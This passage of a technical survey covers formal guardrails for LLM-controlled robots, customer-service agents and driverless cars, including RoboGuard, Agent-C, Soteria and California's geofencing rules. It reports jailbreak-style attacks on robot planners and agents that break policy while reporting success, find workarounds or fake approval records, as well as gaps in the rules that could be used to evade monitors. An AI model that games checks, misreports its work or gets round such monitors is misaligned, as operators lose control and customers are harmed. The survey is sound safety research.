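The published algorithm either keeps the whole proposed plan or drops it, although Ravichandran and colleagues say that the synthesis step follows the plan as closely as safety allows. If one step of a ten-step plan is forbidden, the algorithm discards the other nine too. Its fallback is a specification rather than a list of actions, and a robot that does nothing satisfies every formula in the table.

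### How many unsafe plans got through

The researchers tested RoboGuard with a planner based on GPT-4o, on randomised maps of a laboratory, an office floor and the outside of an office park. They used several types of attack to provoke unsafe plans, with 210 trials for each. Under the most effective attack, the robot would have carried out 92.3% of the unsafe plans without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. In the most demanding test, the figure with RoboGuard rose to 5.2%. When the researchers asked directly for the harmful behaviour, the planner without RoboGuard complied 1.3% of the time, so the 92.3% figure describes a worst case.

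The automaton enforces whatever formulas it receives, so Ravichandran and colleagues trace the remaining failures to missing or unsuitable formulas. In some trials, the second model had to recognise that a hammer could serve as a weapon. In the office tests, 4.3% of unsafe plans got through when this model reasoned step by step first, compared with 12.8% when it did not. Raising the model's temperature, which makes its output more random, made no difference when it reasoned first, but without reasoning the failure rate rose to 25.7%.

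Each check uses one query to the second model and about 4,330 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The automaton adds almost no time. *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) timed RoboGuard's automaton check at about half a millisecond.

RoboGuard did not block any safe task in these tests, but each setting had only ten such tasks, most as simple as inspecting a plant or counting chairs. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, tested a wider range of commands, and RoboGuard did much worse. It accepted 62 of 83 safe commands and 39 of 100 unsafe ones. Their own system, SafeGate, accepted 77 of the safe commands and none of the unsafe ones. They designed both SafeGate and the set of commands, which probably favours SafeGate, but the gap is large.

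Much of the difference comes from hazards that no rule covers. RoboGuard approved 28 of 30 hazardous scenarios in a simulated household, including all ten in which important information was missing and all ten in which the danger arose only after the task was finished. For example, "Bring the bottle to the person in the bedroom" breaks no rule, but nobody has told the robot what is in the bottle. SafeGate can ask the user instead of accepting or rejecting, whereas RoboGuard has to decide with the information it has. SafeGate also asks for a new rule when it identifies a hazard that its library of safety conditions does not cover.

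RoboGuard adapts when the map changes. In a test on a real wheeled robot, the plan was to find a person and collide with them. The map showed no people at first, so RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore. Once the robot found someone and added them to the map, RoboGuard generated a formula that kept the robot away from them. Across all the real-robot tests, RoboGuard stopped every unsafe plan and allowed every safe one. Ravichandran and colleagues think it did better on the real robot than in simulation because they could make the simulated scenes harder.

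An engineer can also change the general rules without retraining anything. For a disaster-response robot, the researchers dropped the privacy rule, because the robot's job is to find people, and added one against obstructing first responders. With the new rules, RoboGuard let through 2.5% of unsafe plans, compared with 97.5% when the planner ran alone, and still allowed all the safe tasks.

### Constraints from the user, checked by an expert

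Yang and colleagues' earlier system, the Safety Chip, uses specific constraints that a person states in English, such as "never put the book in the mailbox". A language model translates each one into LTL using a fixed vocabulary of objects and relations, and an expert checks the formulas. The system combines them into one automaton, which checks each action as the planner proposes it. When the automaton blocks an action, a language model explains the violation and the planner tries again from that step instead of starting over.

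In one example, a robot had to deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten constraints. The planner first proposed walking to the bedside table, but the monitor blocked this because the robot had to visit the bookshelf first. The monitor later stopped the robot from picking up the book before it had turned on the coffee machine. Once the book was on the shelf, the planner declared the task done, but the monitor rejected this because the robot still had to put some mail on the office table and visit the television, then a statue. In a step-by-step check, "eventually" rules like these rarely block an action, but they can prevent the planner from ending the task.

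The Safety Chip's simulated tests show how much the expert's check helps. A planner based on GPT-4 carried out household tasks under one to five constraints. In one set of tests, the constraints covered the order of visiting rooms, and in the other they also covered handling objects.

| Planner | Task success, rooms | Constraints kept, rooms | Task success, objects | Constraints kept, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
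| No constraints given | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Constraints in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

Mistranslation did harm in two ways, by permitting violations and by blocking actions that the task needed. The 100% in the last row is not very surprising, because the simulator supplied the truth of every proposition and an automaton with correct formulas could hardly fail. The 98% task success is more informative, because it shows that the planner could usually find another way after a refusal.

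On a real four-legged robot with up to ten constraints, the Safety Chip again satisfied all of them and completed 98% of tasks. A planner with the constraints in its prompt satisfied them in 34% of runs, and in no run with more than five constraints. In three other tests, where the constraints contradicted the task, the Safety Chip stopped without a violation, while the planners without it continued and broke the constraints.

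RoboGuard has no expert in the loop, and adding one would be hard because the formulas change whenever the map does. Checking formulas is not easy either. One of the ten constraints was "you can visit the hallway at most three times", and the hallway appears 13 times in its formula.

Specialists make mistakes too. Tumova and colleagues' introduction to the subject uses the formula $\neg \mathbf{G}\,\text{epoxy}$ to keep a robot off an epoxy floor. This means "not always on the epoxy", so a robot that crosses the floor every day still satisfies the formula if it is off the floor at least once. The intended formula is $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{epoxy}$.

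RoboGuard's doorway formula has a similar problem. The second model's stated reason was that the robot must leave the doorway immediately, but $\mathbf{F}$ only requires it to leave eventually. The formula doesn't guarantee even that, because its propositions stand for actions, not places. Any later action other than going to the doorway makes $\text{goto(doorway\_1)}$ false. The automaton would therefore accept a plan to drive to the doorway and then inspect the door, although the robot would still be in the way. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a planner given the wrong formula will pursue the wrong task.

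### The route between two symbols

Even with a correct formula, the check can miss a violation if the plan leaves out part of what the robot will do. Suppose the rule is $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{goto(construction)}$ and the only way to the laboratory runs through the construction area. RoboGuard's automaton accepts the plan "goto(lab)" because it contains no forbidden action, and the navigation software then takes the robot through the construction area.

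Das and colleagues built 12 cases of this kind, and RoboGuard's check accepted the unsafe plan in all of them. In some cases the cause was an "inspect" command rather than a "goto" command, because inspecting an object also sends the robot to it. In a separate test with 14 plans from a real language-model planner, the check accepted two unsafe routes. It caught two others because the planner happened to list the construction area as a stop. It gave no verdict on five more plans because the planner wrote its "inspect" commands in a format the checker could not read.

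Their remedy is to expand each action into the regions that the robot will pass through before the automaton reads the plan. If the navigation software might choose between several routes, the program has to check all of them. It does this by searching over combinations of the robot's location, the automaton's state and the current position in the plan. With $|V|$ regions, $|Q|$ automaton states and $m$ actions, there are at most

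$$|V|\,|Q|\,(m+1)$$

combinations. The same search can find the shortest safe detour, although this helps only if the navigation software can be made to follow it.

In 90 simulated tests with a hazard on the shortest route, the search found a safe detour in 72. In the other 18, no safe detour existed within the permitted length. Simply deleting the forbidden region from the map and planning again gave the same answers in all 90. The automaton is useful when a rule depends on what the robot has already done, such as a rule that it may enter an area only after passing a checkpoint. Deleting that area would also rule out the permitted visits.

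The check assumes an accurate map, which Ravichandran and colleagues list as a requirement. It would be invalid if the map omitted a person or showed a path that has since closed. The camera-based robot from the previous section, also by Ravichandran and colleagues, needs no map in advance, but its vision-language model takes about four seconds to respond, and in some of its failures it recognised the hazard too late.

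A check before execution also cannot detect what goes wrong afterwards. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, simulated a guardrail modelled on RoboGuard alongside their own system, which also monitors execution. The two were equally good at stopping unauthorised actions in advance. Their system detected 61.3% of the violations that arose during execution, while the RoboGuard-style guardrail detected none. The real RoboGuard would probably detect some, since it checks new plans against an updated map, but it cannot detect when an approved action is going badly.

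Some dangers have no symbol in the rules. "Goto(kitchen)" is the same proposition whether the robot moves slowly or quickly, and whether the cup it carries is empty or full of hot coffee. Ravichandran and colleagues accept that LTL may be the wrong language when safety depends on how the robot moves. Signal temporal logic, which Tumova and colleagues also describe, helps only when the relevant quantities, such as distance and speed, can be measured. It can set limits on those quantities, and it gives each rule a margin that shows how close the robot came to breaking it.

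### Combining learned behaviours at run time

RoboGuard and the Safety Chip check actions that already have names. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues, 2026) uses an automaton to choose between short movements that a robot arm has learned from demonstrations. The demonstrations might show the arm opening a drawer or switching off a light, but they never show the sequence that the user later requests as an LTL formula.

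At each step, the learned policy proposes several short movements. A second network, trained on the same demonstrations, predicts which propositions will be true after the next change in the scene, such as "light off". The controller uses this prediction to estimate the probability $P(q' \mid A)$ that movement $A$ will take the automaton to state $q'$. It then chooses the movement with the highest score:

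$$U(A) = \sum_{q'} P(q' \mid A)\, \gamma^{d(q')}$$

Here $d(q')$ is the number of transitions from $q'$ to an accepting state, and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. A trap scores zero. After the movement, the controller updates the automaton with what actually happened and repeats the process.

Neither network needs retraining when the formula changes. In simulated manipulation tasks with a drawer, a sliding door, a switch and a button, the controller completed 94.3% of runs across six composite instructions. It was also tested on a real arm that had learned to pour crackers from a box into two bowls. The arm alternated between the bowls for three full cycles in all five trials, although no demonstration contained the repeated cycle.

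The score does not make a rule a hard constraint, however. Suppose the automaton is one transition from acceptance and $\gamma$ is 0.5. A movement with a 70% chance of reaching acceptance and a 30% chance of falling into a trap scores 0.7. A movement that is certain to leave the automaton's state unchanged scores 0.5, so the controller chooses the riskier movement. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the safe movement scores 0.9 and the controller chooses it instead. $\gamma$ therefore works like the size of a penalty, and Zoellner and colleagues do not guarantee that the robot will satisfy its formula.

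Constraints that the user first states at run time need a different method, because the networks were trained only on a fixed set of propositions. For example, a user might want the arm to avoid a region while it turns off a switch. The controller first picks a movement as before, then uses a learned model of the arm's motion to predict the smallest margin by which the arm will clear the region. It then adjusts the movement in small steps to increase this margin. The researchers tested three such constraints and counted a run as a success only if the robot both completed the task and respected the constraint.

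| Constraint | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a region while turning off the switch | 42% | 98% |
| Hold the gripper at a set angle while moving the door | 0% | 82% |
| Keep the gripper open while closing the drawer | 0% | 98% |

The average rose from 14% to 92.7% without any new demonstrations. The method works for these constraints because the robot can calculate how close it is to breaking them. The method would not work for "don't make the guests nervous", because the vocabulary has no proposition for that constraint and the robot has no margin to increase.

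## Company policies as limits on software agents

A customer-service agent built on a language model acts by calling tools, which are functions such as "look up a customer" or "refund an order". Suppose a shop allows no refund before the agent has verified the customer's identity, and none above $100 without a manager's approval. The household robot's fridge rule needed only the names of actions, but these refund rules also depend on the order, amount and account in each call.

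Companies usually put their policies in the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow them. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested this with a small model, GPT-4o-mini, as a simulated airline agent. In 78% of its failures, no tool reported an error, although the final database was wrong. Many tools carry out any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids, so the agent can violate the policy and report success without anyone noticing.

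### Discarding a forbidden call before it runs

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, a safety filter with a small language for rules about sequences of calls. The shop's approval rule could look like this:

$$\text{Before}\big(\text{refund}(o,a),\;\; a>100,\;\; \text{approve}(o',a'),\;\; o'=o \wedge a'\ge a\big).$$

The four parts are the call that needs permission, the condition under which the rule applies, the call that must come first, and what the two calls must have in common. The identity rule has the same form. Its earlier call looks up a customer, and its last part requires this customer to own the order. Agent-C reads the owner from the shop's database through a function that the tool's developer supplies.

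Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic, which can make statements about all calls or about the existence of one. If $t$ numbers the calls in order, the approval rule becomes

$$\forall t\,\Big[\text{call}_t=\text{refund} \wedge a_t>100 \;\rightarrow\; \exists t'<t:\ \text{call}_{t'}=\text{approve} \wedge o_{t'}=o_t \wedge a_{t'}\ge a_t\Big].$$

Before a call runs, Agent-C adds it to the record of earlier calls and checks whether any continuation could satisfy the rules. It does this with Z3, a program that tests whether formulas can all be true together. If no continuation could satisfy the rules, as when a refund comes before an identity check, Agent-C discards the call. As in the Safety Chip, a rule such as "send a receipt after every refund" doesn't block the refund, but Agent-C ends the session in an error state if the agent tries to finish without sending the receipt.

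With an open-weight model, Agent-C has access to the probability of each possible next token. The model writes the tool's name and then its arguments, and if an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C can erase and regenerate just that argument. Z3 then checks the complete call against the rules. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C erases it and samples another, with a penalty on repeating the same violation. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal all these probabilities, so with those models Agent-C has to prompt again from the start. After a set number of failed attempts, it records an error message for the model to read before the next try.

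Suppose a customer asks for a $150 refund. If the model writes the refund call immediately, Agent-C discards it, and the model has to ask for an email address and look the customer up. A second attempt fails because nobody has approved the amount. Once the record contains an approval for at least $150 on that order, the refund goes through. In both versions of Agent-C, the model can write a forbidden call, but it never reaches the shop's database.

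Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. They used three sizes of the open model Qwen3 and two closed models. With Agent-C, the models followed the rules in every run. In the table, a success is a task completed without a violation.

| Model and domain | Conformance without Agent-C | Success without | Success with |
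|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

They also wrote 17 tasks in each domain in which the customer pushes for something forbidden. Sonnet 4.5 without Agent-C carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of the retail tasks, while no model with Agent-C did so in either domain.

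Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds per task with Agent-C and 333 without it, a 44% increase, while peak memory rose by only 3%. Erasing part of a call instead of prompting again reduced the text the model had to write, by 54% for the smallest Qwen3 model on airline tasks, where it also raised success slightly.

### What the agent does after a refusal

A check that refuses a forbidden action prevents harm, but the agent still has to finish the task. Reddy and colleagues added four hand-written checks to their airline agent, and on one task the agent kept triggering the same refusal and failed all five trials. Earlier steps can also leave an agent with no permitted way to finish. Under τ-bench's retail policy, an agent may change the items in a pending order only once and cannot cancel the order afterwards. If it changes an item and then finds that the customer also wanted to cancel,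 a filter can correctly block the cancellation, but the customer is stuck with the order.

One remedy is to make the refusal more helpful. *MENTOR* (2026) returns advice naming the call that has to come first, and can also make calls that advance the task more likely while the model is writing. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, go further and have the model write a complete plan before it calls any tool. A plan for the refund might be:

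1. Look up the customer. If there is no match, stop.
2. Look up the order. If it belongs to someone else, stop.
3. If the amount is at most $100, refund it.
4. If it is more, request approval. Refund the amount if the manager agrees, and stop otherwise.

Soteria translates the plan into conditions for Dafny, an automated program verifier, which checks that each call meets its tool's requirements (such as a positive amount), that the plan never gets stuck, and that every path through it satisfies every rule. Dafny would reject a plan in which step 3 covered only refunds below $100 and step 4 only refunds above $100, because a refund of exactly $100 would have no next step. To check the rules, the translation keeps a numbered log of calls, in which each refund needs an identity check with a lower number. When a check fails, the planner receives the error and tries again, up to eight times.

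Long plans are hard to get right, so Soteria has a library of sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. Each sub-plan has a contract stating its requirements and guarantees. Soteria verifies a sub-plan once, then relies on its contract wherever a larger plan uses it. In airline tests with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed verification with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

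A verified plan helps only if the model follows it. While the task runs, the model sees the remaining steps as a flowchart. It may choose other calls, but a monitor blocks any that would break a rule. If the model tries to refund the $150 right after looking up the order, the monitor blocks the call, and the flowchart shows requesting approval as the next step. The plan also includes an ending to use if the manager refuses. With Agent-C, the model would have to work out both steps itself.

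A stricter mode permits only the calls in the plan, so it would block even a harmless lookup of another order. When no plan passes all the checks, Soteria normally uses the best partly verified plan, adds warnings about the unverified rules, and relies on the monitor. But the monitor cannot make the agent take a later action that a rule requires, such as sending a receipt after a refund, so Soteria's perfect test score does not guarantee that the agent will always follow such rules.

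### Does a verified plan finish more tasks?

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, which involve files, documents and command-line work. Soteria had no violations. The alternatives included a language-model judge and two rule-based monitors, and the best result among them was 93% of tasks without a violation. Soteria's success rate was on average 1.7 times that of the best alternative.

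| Model and benchmark | Completed, no guardrail | Completed without violations, no guardrail | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 48.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, retail | 27.2% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Toolathlon | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

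Some of this advantage comes from not counting completed tasks that contain a violation. On Toolathlon, Opus completed fewer tasks with Soteria than with no guardrail, so He and colleagues' conclusion that safety and utility need not be traded off doesn't hold there. The retail gain is much more convincing, because Soteria still leads by a wide margin when completed tasks with violations are counted. Without a plan, Opus made the required database change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and it handed 23 customers to a human. The plan specified which change to make and when.

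He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. With verified plans and sub-plans but no monitor, Gemini 3 Flash completed 62% of tasks, only 38% without a violation. Adding the monitor removed every violation and left the completion rate at 62%. With GPT-5.4-mini, the monitor also raised completion from 54% to 60%. In a separate test of five runs with fewer planning attempts, GPT-5.4-mini's success averaged 50.8% with Soteria and 48.0% with AgentSpec, an existing rule-based monitor. The confidence intervals overlapped.

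Blocking forbidden actions can also raise task completion without any plan. Reddy and colleagues judged success only by the final state of the database, and their four checks raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A forbidden cancellation leaves the database permanently wrong, so blocking it gives the agent a chance to take the correct action. Of the 31 additional successes, 25 were on tasks where a check had blocked an action.

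Soteria's monitor takes almost no time, but its planner can make a task more expensive. With Opus, an airline task cost $0.80 under Soteria and $0.32 without a guardrail, because the planner writes a new plan after every message from the customer. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and there Soteria cut the cost from $0.97 to $0.43.

### From a policy document to formal rules

He and colleagues had a language model draft the formulas, then compared them with the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 98 rules in total. They also corrected and added rules while auditing the results, so the final set benefited from what they learned from the tests.

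Kamath and colleagues wrote their rules by hand, then had Sonnet 4.5 write a second set for the retail policy. Qwen3-8B achieved the same conformance and success with either set. But Sonnet's prompt included a finished example rule and a list of the available database functions, so people had already done part of the work of writing the second set.

Unchecked rules can make an agent useless. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a 26-billion-parameter model extract rules from the τ²-bench policies. The model turned an instruction to authenticate the user first into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. This included the two tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could have got past that point. Their compiler detects this problem by checking whether a rule blocks the only tools that could satisfy it. It repaired or rejected 37% of the airline candidate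 rules and 13% of the retail ones for structural defects.

A rule can also be well formed but wrong. A telecoms policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the extracted rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations and finding that the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

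Many agents have no separate policy document. *AgenTest* (2026) extracts rules from an agent's instructions and tool descriptions, and warns that these may leave some of the business's expectations unstated. When a document exists, a model may follow its wording too closely. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a system for reviewing documents, therefore rewrites its first draft of each rule to capture the effect the policy is meant to prevent.

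### Perfect conformance to an imperfect rule

Soteria's tests use the same formulas to block calls and to count violations. If a rule is missing or too weak, the monitor lets through calls that the company policy forbids, and the score stays at 100%.

The retail policy that Kamath and colleagues reprint allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but Soteria's printed rule accepts any payment method in the customer's profile. In one of Kamath and colleagues' adversarial tasks, a customer who paid by credit card demands a refund through PayPal. An agent could agree to this and still follow Soteria's rule. Agent-C's rule blocks the PayPal refund, but it accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its identifier, so the refund tool would have to check that the card exists and belongs to the customer.

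Soteria's printed identity rule requires that the agent has searched for the customer, but not that the search found anyone. Its airline rule on compensation is meant to allow $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the formula accepts either amount in either case. The paper by He and colleagues abbreviates some formulas, so their software may be stricter.

The shop's approval rule has gaps too. An agent could split the $150 refund into two of $75, each below the limit, unless the rule counts the total already refunded on the order. It could also use one approval for several refunds, because the formula requires only that an approval came earlier. Yu and colleagues' system avoids this by accepting each confirmation for only one attempt, so even a retry needs a new one.

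A record of a customer's approval may be false. Kamath and colleagues gave the model a tool for recording that the customer had confirmed an action. Their rule checks that the model called this tool, but the model could call it without the customer's agreement. Yu and colleagues' system accepts facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, not from the model's claims.

They also scored their system against a separately written set of rules. The share of database-changing calls that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tasks. These figures look worse than Soteria's, but unlike Soteria's score, they can reveal errors in the extracted rules.

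### Should the model decide?

One argument for letting a capable model interpret written policies is that they have gaps. In one airline test without a guardrail, the agent upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it. The benchmark counted this as a success, while He and colleagues call it a workaround that the policy does not permit. Yet the rules printed in their paper, written as formulas, would allow it if the agent looked up the upgraded reservation and checked that no flight had departed. A model that takes into account why the airline restricts cancellations might do better than the formulas.

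Fixed checks can also be far too strict. Reddy and colleagues audited a check on baggage changes and found that only 2 of its 42 refusals were correct. Stronger models also need less help. On retail tasks, Agent-C raised Qwen3-32B's success rate by 28 percentage points and Sonnet 4.5's by only 4.

Reddy and colleagues reply that a better model makes violations rarer, whereas a check blocks a known forbidden action every time it applies. They found that GPT-5.2 still attempted forbidden changes and that their checks raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%, though they did not repeat this experiment. Better reasoning also doesn't help much when the model has been misled about the facts. In one task, the customer gives a false booking time to get a cancellation. The checks read the real time from the database, and agents with them handled the task correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without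 them succeeded at most once in 16. Sonnet 4.5 followed company policy in 93% of ordinary retail tasks but in only 24% of those where the customer pushed for something forbidden.

This reply works for rules that a program can check using the database and the proposed call, and Reddy and colleagues limit their claim to those rules. *Sapien* (2026) combines the two approaches. It uses formal rules for the order and contents of calls, and a language model for conditions written in ordinary English. In the shop, a program can confirm that the customer owns the order and that a manager approved $150, but the manager still has to decide whether a scratched kettle deserves a refund.

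## Emergency no-go zones for driverless cars

A driverless taxi may need to obey a rule that nobody could have written before it set off, such as avoiding a building on its route that has just caught fire. Since July 1, 2026, California law has required manufacturers to accept such rules while their cars are on the road. An emergency official sends a message identifying an area, and the manufacturer has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. This is an elicited constraint, but it comes from a public authority instead of a user, and it expires.

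According to a 2023–24 California bill about data collection, driverless cars had recently shut down in intersections, caused gridlock and obstructed emergency vehicles. The geofencing rule comes from a separate bill, Assembly Bill 1777, which became law in September 2024. Other states have had similar trouble. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas will require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets after robotaxis blocked first responders.

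### What the message contains

The statute, section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code (reproduced by FindLaw), allows any "emergency response official" to send a message. Such officials include, but are not limited to, dispatchers, peace officers and first responders. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' regulations, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, define first responders as police, fire and emergency medical staff. Officials may send a message only in an emergency, meaning something sudden and unexpected that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. A street closed for a parade would presumably not qualify under that definition.

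The official can identify the place by a street address, an intersection, coordinates or any other customary method, and can send the message by any commonly available means. The message must also give an initial duration, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency. An official may extend the duration if necessary.

However, a car has to avoid an area, and an address identifies only a point. If a message gives only "400 Main Street", someone has to decide whether that means the front of one building or the surrounding four blocks. Santos and colleagues' robot had the same difficulty when it had to turn a phrase into an area of floor. An official can avoid the problem by naming the boundary streets, but the statute does not require this.

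Officials and manufacturers also have to set up the channel in advance. After an official gives notice that they want to start sending messages, the manufacturer has 30 business days to provide the necessary information. A fire department that first contacts a company during a fire may therefore be unable to send it a zone.

The statute covers only manufacturers whose vehicles run without a human operator on board. It exempts heavy trucks from some requirements, such as a voice link for people near the vehicle, but not from geofencing. However, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the regulations for commercial service, requires manufacturers to certify compliance with the geofencing rule only for vehicles under 10,001 pounds.

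### Two minutes to do what?

Accounts of the deadline differ. Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs* says cars must "immediately exit" the area. The California DMV's own announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), says manufacturers must direct their fleets "to leave the identified areas within two minutes", which a reader could take to mean that the cars must be gone in two minutes.

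Under the statute, the manufacturer "shall issue direction to its fleet" within two minutes of receiving the message, instructing vehicles to leave or avoid the area. The deployment regulation sets the same deadline for sending the instruction. Neither text sets a time by which the area must be clear.

The confusion may come from the bill's official summary. The summary in the May 2024 draft, California Legislature's *Autonomous vehicles* (2024), has the same ambiguous word order as the later announcement, although the operative text is clear. An earlier summary had the manufacturer direct "an autonomous vehicle in the affected area", which would have missed cars that were about to drive in. The May draft corrected this by having the manufacturer direct its whole fleet.

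Some cars may still enter the zone legally. At 25 miles per hour, a car covers about 0.8 miles in two minutes, so one that is half a mile away when the official sends the message can be inside the zone before its manufacturer has to act. The two-minute limit also applies only to sending the direction, not to its arrival at the car, although the deployment regulation requires manufacturers to monitor the communication link continuously and to describe what happens if it fails.

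### Removing streets from the route graph

Manufacturers have not published their route planners, so the following account of what a planner must do is inferred from the rule rather than from any company's software.

A route planner can represent a city as a graph, in which intersections are points and road segments are the links between them, each with a travel time. Let $E_Z$ be the segments that lie at least partly in the zone, $t_0$ the time when the direction reaches the car and $t_1$ the time when the zone expires. If $e_t$ is the segment that the car is on at time $t$, the constraint is

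$$e_t \notin E_Z \quad \text{for } t_0 \le t < t_1.$$

For a car outside the zone, the planner can delete the segments in $E_Z$, find the quickest remaining route and restore the segments at $t_1$. This is the same operation as removing the rug from the household robot's model.

If a car is already inside the zone when the constraint arrives, it violates the constraint immediately, whatever the planner does. If the planner deletes the zone's road segments, the car's current road is no longer in the graph, so the planner can't find a route out. The car might then fall back to what the DMV calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop for when a trip cannot or should not continue. It would stop inside the emergency zone, which the rule is meant to prevent.

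Cars inside therefore need a separate exit task, in which the planner may use the zone's segments until the car is out and may not use them again until the zone expires. In temporal logic, over the life of the zone, one formula covers both kinds of car:

$$\mathbf{F}\,\text{outside} \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\,(\text{outside} \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,\text{outside}).$$

The car must get outside the no-go zone at some point, and once outside it must stay there. A car that starts outside must therefore never enter. The formula sets no deadline for leaving, so the planner must also minimise the time the car takes to leave.

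### Three cars and a gas leak

Suppose a dispatcher reports a gas leak at 14:00 and closes several blocks for an hour. The manufacturer sends the direction at 14:02, the last permitted moment, and it reaches three cars immediately. Car A is outside the zone. Car B is inside, taking a passenger to an address on the far side. Car C is inside, on a one-way lane with a fire engine blocking the end.

| Car | Quickest route without the zone | Route after the direction | Out of the zone |
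|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 minutes, through the zone | 11 minutes, around it | Never enters |
| B | 6 minutes, the first 4 in the zone | 10 minutes, the first 1 in the zone | 14:03 |
| C | 5 minutes, by the lane | None | Unknown |

Car A loses three minutes. If its destination were inside the zone, the car could not reach it until 15:00, and the company would have to offer the passenger another place to get out.

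Car B shows that "leave" is imprecise. Its original route also leads out of the zone, at 14:06, so a planner that kept to that route would eventually satisfy the formula. Turning back to the nearest exit would get the car out three minutes sooner but make the passenger four minutes later. A planner that added a penalty for time in the zone would turn back only if it treated each minute there as worse than 1 minute 20 seconds of delay. Under the exit task, the car turns back regardless, because leaving the zone takes priority over the trip.

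The geofencing provisions do not mention passengers, so it is unclear whether the car may stop inside the zone to let someone out. Stopping would be sensible if the passenger lived two doors away but dangerous if the street were full of gas. The deployment regulation requires a two-way link so that remote staff can talk to passengers when something endangers them, and a person could therefore make that decision.

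Car C has no feasible plan. By itself, it can at best stop where it obstructs as little as possible, keep checking whether the lane has cleared, and call for help. The same statute provides for a telephone line that a remote operator must answer within 30 seconds, and a voice device on the car that reaches an operator equally quickly. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. A firefighter could therefore have it reverse up the one-way lane, which its route planner would probably not consider.

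Whether the planner can find an exit also depends on the car's map. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) has warned that cars whose maps omit some roads may be unable to use those roads for a detour or an evacuation, and may block them for everyone else. If an open alley led off car C's lane but was missing from its map, the planner would find no way out, even though a human driver could turn into the alley.

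### Who ends the zone?

The DMV's first draft of the regulations kept a zone in place until the requesting agency cleared it. SFMTA (2025) objected in a letter prepared with the city's police and fire departments. Under the statute, a zone expires unless someone extends it, whereas the draft would have made busy dispatchers and first responders remember to cancel every one. SFMTA added that some emergencies involve several agencies and restrict a road for days, while in others traffic can return before the last responders have left.

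California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) reports comments that the draft was inconsistent with the statute and went beyond it. The department agreed and restored the statutory model. A city with driverless cars on its streets wanted the same change, so the objection was not just industry lobbying.

The draft was conservative in that, if everyone forgot about the zone, cars would have kept avoiding a street that was safe again. Under the final rule, they may instead return to a street that is still dangerous. The city's argument about workload is good, but the final rule still requires someone to remember the zone when an emergency lasts longer than expected.

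There is also no procedure for ending a zone early. Under the deployment regulation, it stays in place for its initial duration, or longer if an official extends it. If the gas leak turns out to be a false alarm after ten minutes, the cars are still supposed to stay away for the other fifty. Officials can reduce this unnecessary time by choosing a short duration and extending it if needed, but that requires more messages.

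The expiry of a no-go zone also complicates planning. A car that expects to reach the zone at 15:02 may plan to drive through it because the zone expires at 15:00. If an officer extends the zone at 14:58, the car has four minutes to find another route. A more cautious planner could treat an extension as likely and take the detour from the start, but the rule does not require this.

Manufacturers objected mostly to the other emergency provisions. The draft would have required every car to have an override that lets responders move it by hand. Companies replied that some purpose-built vehicles have no manual controls and that the federal regulator is responsible for vehicle design. Other commenters feared that people would misuse published override instructions. The DMV now requires access to an override only on vehicles that have one. If car C has no steering wheel, the firefighter depends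 on the remote operator to move it.

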